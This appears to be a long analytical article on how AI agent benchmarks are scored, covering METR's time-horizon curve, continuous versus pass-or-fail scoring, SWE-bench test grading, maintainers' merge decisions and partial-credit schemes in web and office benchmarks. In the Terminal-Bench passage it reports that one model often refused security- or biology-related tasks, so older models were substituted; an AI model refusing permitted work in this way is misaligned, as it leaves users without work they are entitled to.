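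METR also judged people on RE-Bench by a pass mark it worked out afterwards, although they had been told to get the highest score they could in eight hours. METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions, so agents presumably face the same mismatch, which can affect results. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7, and an agent can choose between a safe method that always scores 0.6 and a risky one that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise. An agent seeking the highest average score would choose the safe method, which averages 0.6 against 0.5 but never passes. METR counts incompletely stated scoring rules among 16 features that make a task "messier". In its 2025 data, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

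Once METR has the pass rates and task lengths, it fits this curve for each agent:

P(agent passes task) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is σ(0), or 50%. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The curve predicts success on 66% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of similar tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate.

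### How the curve differs from item response theory

The two-parameter model of item response theory uses the results of all agents to estimate a difficulty and a slope for every task. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance at log *t* and estimates a slope for each agent. An agent's horizon therefore doesn't change when METR tests other agents, and it is measured in hours rather than on an arbitrary scale. METR also has far fewer parameters to estimate, because it has many more tasks than agents. However, it gives up the information functions that would show which tasks are worth running. It also treats two tasks with the same human time as equally hard, even if every agent passes one and none passes the other.

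Because METR's formula gives each agent its own slope, better results can produce a shorter horizon. The estimates depend on the lengths of the tasks passed as well as the weighted number of passes, whereas in the Rasch model only an agent's total matters. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

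If all agents share one fixed slope, an extra pass on any task can only raise the horizon. Barry found that a shared slope also gave the most accurate predictions for task families left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer it. Using a shared slope brings METR's method closer to the Rasch model.

METR's published horizons include the following, all from January 2026 except the last. In March, METR corrected an error in the fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

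| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. METR says on its results page that any measurement above 16 hours on this suite is unreliable.

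### Continuous scores in the same curve

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that pass marks have the most effect on hard tasks such as RE-Bench, where partial progress by early 2025 models usually scored 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about two of its 56 RE-Bench runs (4%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, had passed about six (11%), although it did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HCAST (46% against 58%). With so few passes, a model's pass rate on RE-Bench depended largely on luck.

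METR also tried using continuous scores. Its fitting procedure uses the average result on each task, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so an average score can replace a pass rate. With continuous scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. METR thought this made better use of the RE-Bench results but overstated the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks an average score of 0.5 is easier to get than human-level performance in half of all runs. It also thought the resulting growth rate was probably too high, because longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores.

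The objection about the level is correct about what the number means, because an average score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. A horizon based on continuous scores is the task length at which the average score is 0.5, and anyone who reads it as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time will be misled.

However, the size of the overstatement depends on where each task's pass mark is on its scale. With a pass mark of 0.4, an agent that always scores 0.45 would pass every run but average less than half. METR could remove much of this bias by rescaling each task so that the pass mark becomes 0.5. An agent whose scores are spread evenly around 0.5 would then average 0.5 and pass half its runs, so the two rules would give the same result for that task. The results would still differ for tasks well above or below the agent's level, where average scores change more gradually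 than pass rates, so the continuous curve would be flatter.

The doubling of the horizon also looks larger than the change in scores behind it. With β at about 1, moving the horizon from one hour to two raises the predicted result on an eight-hour task from 11% to 20%, so a little partial credit on the longest tasks is enough to double the horizon.

METR's objection about growth depends on the period measured. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes is 10.8 doublings longer. Continuous scoring adds almost one more doubling at the recent end and none at the early end, since GPT-2 could do only tasks that are naturally pass or fail. Over six years, that makes growth about 9% faster. In the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled only about 3.5 times, so one more doubling would make growth 29% faster if GPT-4's horizon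 stayed the same. The scoring rule therefore has little effect on the long-run trend but can account for much of an apparent recent acceleration. In the paper, o3 lay above the long-run trend under both rules.

The bias should also reverse later, because partial credit adds most while agents are making progress below the pass marks and less as they begin to pass. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, METR's pass-or-fail horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings. If continuous scoring also gave Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's nearly two hours would be only 2.6 doublings. A rule that overstated growth up to early 2025 would then give slower growth than pass-or-fail scoring over the following year.

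### A jump on five tasks

RE-Bench shows how sudden progress can look under a pass mark. Barry compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Four of these were from RE-Bench:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 passed | Opus 4.6 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to be a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Build software that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | 25% | 100% |
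| Predict the best size for a language model from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth RE-Bench task every time. The list also included two HCAST tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them in 83% of runs, up from 0% for Opus 4.5, and neither model ever passed the other.

About 15% of METR's suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Between the two models, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 on all tasks, or 1.3 doublings, but only from about 5 hours to 7 on private tasks, or half a doubling. The few public tasks therefore account for more than half of the rise.

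A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a measurement. Barry concluded that the result probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. The weights add to this effect, because the task names suggest that each RE-Bench task is a family of its own. If so, each has full weight, three times that of a task in a family of nine.

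Graded scores might have shown some of this jump in advance. Suppose the pass mark on a task is 0.7, and an agent's scores follow a logistic distribution around its average with a scale of 0.05. If five successive models average 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their pass rates are 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The average score rises steadily, but most of the improvement in pass rate comes from the last two steps. With six runs per model, the first two models would probably fail every run, and the third might too.

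If the evaluator knows the spread, the full score also gives more information about the agent's level than pass or fail does. In this example, each run gives 1/3 with the full score and *p*(1 − *p*) with pass or fail, where *p* is the pass rate. The full score therefore gives almost nine times as much information at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate of 4%, 1.8 times as much at 25% (the rate of Opus 4.5 on two of the tasks), and 1.3 times as much at 50%.

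Graded scores would therefore have helped most in early 2025, when pass rates on RE-Bench were close to zero. METR's continuous-scoring test is evidence that they did show progress then. By the time of Opus 4.5, pass rates already showed that agents could sometimes pass three of the four tasks, and only the chatbot task still had a rate of zero. Even in early 2025, graded scores couldn't have been used to predict when pass rates would jump. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its RE-Bench runs and o3 passed 40%. An agent that discovers a better method can also go straight from a low score to one well above the pass mark.

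### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. One of their models replaces the straight line with a flexible rising curve, *f*, which is the same for all systems. Another is a full item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty:

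log odds of passing = α − β × difficulty, where difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the system's ability, and the slope β is the same for every system and task, as in the Rasch model. The family and task effects measure how much harder or easier a family or a single task is than expected from its length. Nguyen and Fithian compared the models' predictions for task families left out of the fit, using 12 measures of accuracy. Both models did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12, although some of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty.

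The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both changes are tenfold. The estimates change most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

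The flat stretch may come from the time people spend reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which adds to a task's length without making it harder for an agent. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time this way.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the abilities to fit on METR's chart and plotted them. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line model, and closer to them than the new model's horizons were. METR's chart thus seems to record relative ability well, even where its conversion of ability into hours is doubtful. The conversion may not work for tasks longer than those in the current suite, since difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply.

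The reanalysis also shows that repeating a run can add little information. Systems passed all or failed all of their runs on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent that has just failed a two-hour task has an even chance of passing it on the next try.

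All these models use pass-or-fail results. A partial credit model could replace the pass-or-fail part of Nguyen and Fithian's second model, leaving the rest unchanged, so METR could use graded scores and keep its scale of human hours.

### Errors in the human times

A pass mark also affects how long a task appears to be. METR uses the HCAST target score to decide both whether an agent has passed and which human attempts count toward the task's length. A ten-hour human attempt that narrowly misses the target does not affect *t*. Often, fewer than half of human attempts at longer tasks succeed, and the 2025 paper warns that using only the successful ones probably makes these tasks look shorter than they are.

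One of the paper's main authors defended the choice in a later note for METR, arguing that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. For example, the payment scheme encouraged participants to give up early and move on to a task that suited them better. That seems a fair reason to ignore someone who gave up after 20 minutes, but a weaker reason to ignore ten hours of serious work.

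In a November forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

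An error that multiplies all human times by the same number does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies all horizons by that number too and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Only errors that vary with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one of these, the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Continuous scoring also affects long tasks more than short ones, so it can change the growth rate as well as the level of the horizons.

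Random errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the best agents, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Leaving out failures has the opposite effect. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of 4. A rough correction for these errors lowers the best agents' horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

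The scoring rule is one of several choices that change a horizon by a similar amount:

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Continuous scores | Nearly doubles Claude 3.7 Sonnet's |
| Private tasks only | Lowers that of Opus 4.6 by 40% |
| Other reasonable curves | Lowers those of recent models by up to 35% |
| Correction for random error in human times | Lowers those of the best models by about 30% |
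| Failed human attempts included | Raises them by 28 to 47% |
| Move from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 | From −57% (a 2023 version of GPT-4) to +55% (GPT-5) |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 supports this, since it shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 with the same scoring rule and kind of curve.

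### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the suite needed much longer tasks.

Long tasks are hard to make. Timing people on them is expensive, and the 2025 paper notes that realistic long tasks often have success criteria too complex for an automatic grader. Setting a pass mark based on human performance also becomes harder, since several people must spend days on the same problem.

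*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives new time horizons and a second measure, the MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

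The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year. Time Horizon 1.1 reported doubling times of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so the new figure does not indicate a sudden change of pace. How much a different scoring rule would change the 3.6-month figure depends on how many of the new tasks agents partly complete.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

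If METR records only whether a design is useful, every model gets zero, as nearly every run on RE-Bench did at the start of 2025. A graded scale could show whether the designs are getting better, if the graders agree. METR tried such a scale in its 2025 paper, for fixes to its own software. A fix scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it was good enough to merge despite small flaws, and 1 if it was ready as it stood. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%. Outside contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%, and the contractors took more than twice as long over each fix.

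## Software repair: all tests must pass

Most software-repair benchmarks run a set of tests on the agent's code, and the agent succeeds only if every test passes. These benchmarks have no graded score, whereas METR starts with graded scores on some of its tasks and converts them to pass or fail.

### How the benchmarks grade a change

SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task begins with an issue, a report of a fault or a request for a feature, that a developer later resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the developer's change, and must write its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and check whether the agent has solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests already passed and check that the agent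 hasn't broken anything else. The score is 1 if every test in both sets passes, and 0 otherwise.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people checked for fairness, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, both use this rule. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as configuring a system. Its tests check only the final state of the sealed system the agent worked in, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it resolves. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes the same measure for the current version, and the other coding benchmarks it lists also rank agents by pass rate or solve rate.

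The June results below come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. The autumn results come from Snorkel AI.

| Benchmark | Best listed score | Agent's model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
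| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 |
| Agentic Coding 2.0 | 47.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 |
| SWE-bench CLI | 16.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 |

These scores are easy to reproduce. GPT-6 Astra resolves 58.2% of the tasks on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, and InfoQ (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 57.9%. But the scores still depend on what evaluators count as a success. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% for that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI let older Claude models take over in 23 of 267 attempts because Fable 5.1 often refused tasks involving security or biology. If those attempts count as failures, the score is 79.0%.

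### Why partial credit for tests is a bad idea

A change that fixes one fault and introduces another can leave a program worse than before. Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that does nothing passes 98% of the tests. An agent that fixes the fault but stops users from logging in might pass 99%. A score based on the fraction of tests passed would give both agents nearly full marks and rank the harmful change above no change.

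Counting only the fail-to-pass tests removes the credit for doing nothing, but those tests overlap. In its 2025 study of real software issues, METR printed the 26 tests for one task. The agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The issue said the function should not behave like JavaScript's built-in `slice`, which counts the codes separately. But a function that just calls `slice` would pass more than half of the 26 tests. Several of these use plain words such as "hello", where the two methods agree, and one passes whatever the function does. The remaining tests would all fail because of the same mistake. So passing more than half of the tests doesn't mean that more than half of the work is done, and the failures are not separate evidence about the agent's ability.

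METR points out that tests also run quickly, need no human review and work for every new agent. When METR's staff graded code changes by hand, they took about 3.5 minutes per change, even though they knew the code. At that speed, grading one change for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take about 29 hours.

These are good reasons not to give partial credit based on the share of tests passed. They don't rule out other kinds of partial credit, and they depend on the assumption that a change is finished if it passes every test.

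### What the tests miss

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

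Some tests are too strict and reject correct solutions because they require details the agent was never told about. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers judged tests that check too little to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, the top agent, which scores 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little may explain much of this. Agents may also have guessed requirements missing from the task descriptions, or seen the original fixes in training. Small differences in score between the top agents are therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill.

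Repairing tasks can also change scores a lot. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20 others. Claude Opus 5 scores 42.7% on the old version and 53.9% on the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the old version and is seven points behind on the new one, although the runs may have used different settings.

Even sound tests usually don't check whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project. Senior SWE-bench reports both a "basic solve" rate and a "tasteful solve" rate, which adds a judge's score for taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July:

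| Model | Basic solve | Tasteful solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on basic solves and last on tasteful solves. If every tasteful solve is also a basic solve, 63% of Fable 5's basic solves were tasteful, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's.

### Maintainers' decisions

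A change to an open-source project is usually judged by whether a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, would merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared maintainers' decisions on pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, with test results. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by agents built on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to check whether good work was failing the tests, which had happened on one issue out of 27.

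The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, merge rates were 35 percentage points below test pass rates before this adjustment and 24 points below (standard error 2.7) after it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

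Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good changes maintainers reject, but not for bad changes they accept. If they accept one bad change in ten, a merge rate of 34% means about 41% of the changes are good, not 50%. The true gap could therefore be larger than 24 points. But the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

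METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is much weaker. The standard error is 5.5, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human changes averaged about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%, so many of the rejected human changes must have been nearly acceptable. For such changes, a yes-or-no decision depends heavily on who reviews them, and a progress rating loses less information. METR nevertheless converted the ratings to pass or fail at a threshold of 80%, and again found that agents' scores fell by about half.

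The time needed to finish a change could also serve as a graded score. In the 2025 study, METR staff estimated this time for 15 changes by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. The original developers spent an average of 78 minutes on issues from this set. By this measure, the passing changes were about two thirds done and the failing ones nearly 40% done, while binary scoring gave them 1 and 0. METR calls the estimates very rough, and four changes are too few to rely on.

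### A four-level scale

METR's 2025 scale for code changes runs from 0 (fundamental rework) through 0.25 (minor changes needed) and 0.75 (mergeable with small flaws) to 1 (ready). Kwa and colleagues used it to score agents' solutions to six tasks from five issues. They tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with about five runs per model on each task. On three of the tasks, every run scored 0. On a fourth, which had 31 runs in total, only GPT-4o earned any credit. It averaged 0.02 over 12 runs, which must come from a single score of 0.25. A graded scale can't measure progress when nearly every attempt needs fundamental rework.

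Averages on this scale also don't show how many changes were mergeable. GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five runs on another task. That average could come from one mergeable change and four that needed minor changes, or from two mergeable changes and three worthless ones. An item response model avoids this problem by keeping the levels separate.

In the generalized partial credit model (GPCM), the four levels become ordered categories 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a difficulty for each score step. Suppose an issue has a slope of 1 and step difficulties of −1, 1 and 1, so that getting to a minor-changes rating is easy but both later steps are harder. The model then predicts:

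| Ability θ | Fundamental rework | Minor changes needed | Mergeable, small flaws | Ready | Total mergeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46% | 46% | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| 0 | 20% | 53% | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| 1 | 4% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 64% |

From the first row to the second, the share of fundamentally wrong changes falls by more than the share of mergeable changes rises, so a merge rate alone would miss part of the improvement. METR's 2026 review gives a real example, in which Claude Opus 4's changes were hardly more likely to be mergeable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of them passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

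The GPCM ignores the values 0.25 and 0.75. On the same issue, it treats two changes that need minor work as the same evidence of ability as one worthless change and one that is mergeable with small flaws, because the category numbers in each pair add up to 2. METR's values give these pairs totals of 0.5 and 0.75. METR's spacing makes sense if the score represents the value of the work, because becoming mergeable matters most to a project. The graded response model would suit a reviewer's overall judgement as well as the GPCM does.

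All of these models need consistent reviewers, and METR's outside contractors agreed with one another much less than its maintainers did. Based on the correlations between their scores, the average score of about eight contractors would be as reliable as one maintainer's score, assuming that contractors' errors are independent. Contractors needed eight minutes per change, so eight of them would take about an hour, compared with 3.5 minutes for one maintainer. The maintainers might agree less on stronger agents' work, since most of the changes they reviewed were plainly wrong and easy to agree on. The 68% acceptance rate for human changes suggests that agreement is harder on borderline changes.

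### Success in one run, or in all of them

Pass@k and pass^k describe repeated runs without giving credit for unfinished work. If an agent has a chance *p* of passing a task and its runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If an agent passes six of eight runs, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20 ÷ 56, or 36%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 75% gives 42%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

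A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k scores are averages over its tasks, so they depend on how successes are spread across those tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@3 and pass^3. One that solves every task half the time scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o passed 61% of single runs and solved 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only 2%. Khanal and colleagues quote the 25% as pass@8, but it must be pass^8, because an agent's chance of succeeding at least once can't fall as it makes more attempts.

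In software repair, pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. The benchmark has hidden tests to check this, but a developer fixing a new bug usually doesn't.

### Credit for subtasks

When an agent fails every run, pass@k and pass^k are both 0 for every *k*. In April 2026, Khanal and colleagues added a weighted fraction score for such cases, called the graceful degradation score. Each task has three to six subtasks whose weights add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes. They planned to rely on this score where pass^k is close to zero.

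They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model made three runs per task with a basic agent program and three with one that let it keep notes, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. These are the average results with the basic program:

| Human time | Subtask score | Full passes (pass@1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
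| Up to 5 minutes | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 120 minutes or more | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The gap between the two scores widens with task length up to two hours but narrows again on the longest tasks, although Khanal and colleagues conclude that it widens on long tasks. Partial credit has almost no effect on the ranking there. Llama 3.3 70B (subtask score 0.62, pass rate 0.50) and Qwen3 32B (0.60 and 0.52) swap places, and the other eight models keep theirs.

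Software engineering had the steepest decline in average subtask score, from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. On software tasks of 30 minutes or more, the average subtask score was about 0.51 and the pass rate was 43%, so partial credit added only about seven points.

The main reason seems to be that many failed runs achieved nothing. On the longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air failed 31% of its runs, and 25% of all its runs stopped before completing the first subtask. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 18% and 11%. More than half of each model's failures therefore came so early that later checkpoints could earn hardly any credit.

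Few of the models were weak enough to make the new score necessary. On the longest tasks, Mistral Nemo passed 12% of its runs and had a subtask score of 0.23, while Llama 3.1 8B passed 6% and had a subtask score of 0.07. Partial credit separates the two more clearly, but Llama's failed runs earned almost none.

Subtasks can also reintroduce credit for doing nothing. In the study's example of a slow database query, leaving the data intact is worth 0.20. An agent that never touches the program also leaves the data intact, so the grader should give that credit only if the agent's fix works.

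## Web and office tasks: the share of checkpoints reached

A request to book a flight or prepare a slide deck doesn't come with tests, as a software project does, so designers of web and office benchmarks have to write their own list of results to check. Many give credit for each result. Their benchmarks differ in how they add up the credit, whether an agent can lose credit it has earned, and what happens when one part of a task depends on another.

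### Early rules for partial credit

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a progress rate for tasks in household simulations, text games, websites and office tools. For example, the task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it, and put it in the microwave. Each is worth a quarter of the score. For some other tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, a program measures how similar the current table is to the correct one. The progress rate is the highest value reached so far in the run, so it never falls.

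Four of the paper's authors rated 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings correlated with the progress rate at more than 0.95 on every task. But the authors had also written the subgoals, so other raters might have agreed less with the automatic scores.

GPT-4 led the models of the time, with a progress rate of 70.0% and a success rate of 47.9%. Ma and colleagues argue that progress rates separate models better than success rates do. This was true of weak models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, which had success rates of 3.9% and 2.1% but progress rates of 24.6% and 18.9%. On the online shopping tasks, however, success rates separated the models better. GPT-4 and Lemur 70B had similar progress rates (76.5% and 71.8%) but very different success rates (39.0% and 11.6%).

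TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm from December 2024, bases half of a task's score on the share of points earned and gives the other half for finishing the task. The task authors assigned points to each checkpoint according to its importance, and someone who had not worked on the task checked the points.

The combined score is the average of the success rate and the fraction score, so we can calculate the fraction score from the published results. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested in a later revision, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the 175 tasks and had a combined score of 39.3%. Its average fraction score was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3, or 48.3%, and it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. The eight agents built on commercial models rank in the same order on all three measures, but the first agent leads the third by 6.3 percentage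 points in success and only 3.5 in the fraction score.

Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 new tasks in 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack and Airbnb. The two best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each finished 62.3% of the tasks.

On longer tasks, partial credit still makes up most of the score. In *OSWorld 2.0*, which averages 27 checkpoints per task, the best agent in June finished 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0%, but their partial scores were effectively tied, at 48.9% and 49.5%. In a second set of runs, Opus 4.7 could take only one action at a time. It finished 13.9% of the tasks, with a partial score of 49.1%. If the difference in completions between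 the two sets of Opus 4.7 runs is not luck, a partial score can fail to reflect an improvement that matters a great deal to users.

### The same runs under four measures

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* introduced the KNOWS benchmark in September 2026. KNOWS scores every run in four ways. In each of its 110 tasks, an agent must find information on the live web and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes a person over two hours and has about six checkpoints, divided into about 25 evaluation steps. A program checks each step, sometimes with the help of a language model.

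One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds. It has four checkpoints: the title slide (6 steps), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the images (4). Suppose an agent gets everything right on the title and summary slides, four of the eight steps on the content slides, and three of the four on the images. The four measures are then:

| Measure | How it is calculated | This run |
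|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Average checkpoint fraction | Share of steps correct in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints | (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0.81 |
| Step fraction | Share of all the task's steps that are correct | 17 ÷ 22 = 0.77 |

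The benchmark's paper reports results for seven agents. Two were commercial AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The other five used an open-source browser program and received a text description of each page, some with screenshots as well.

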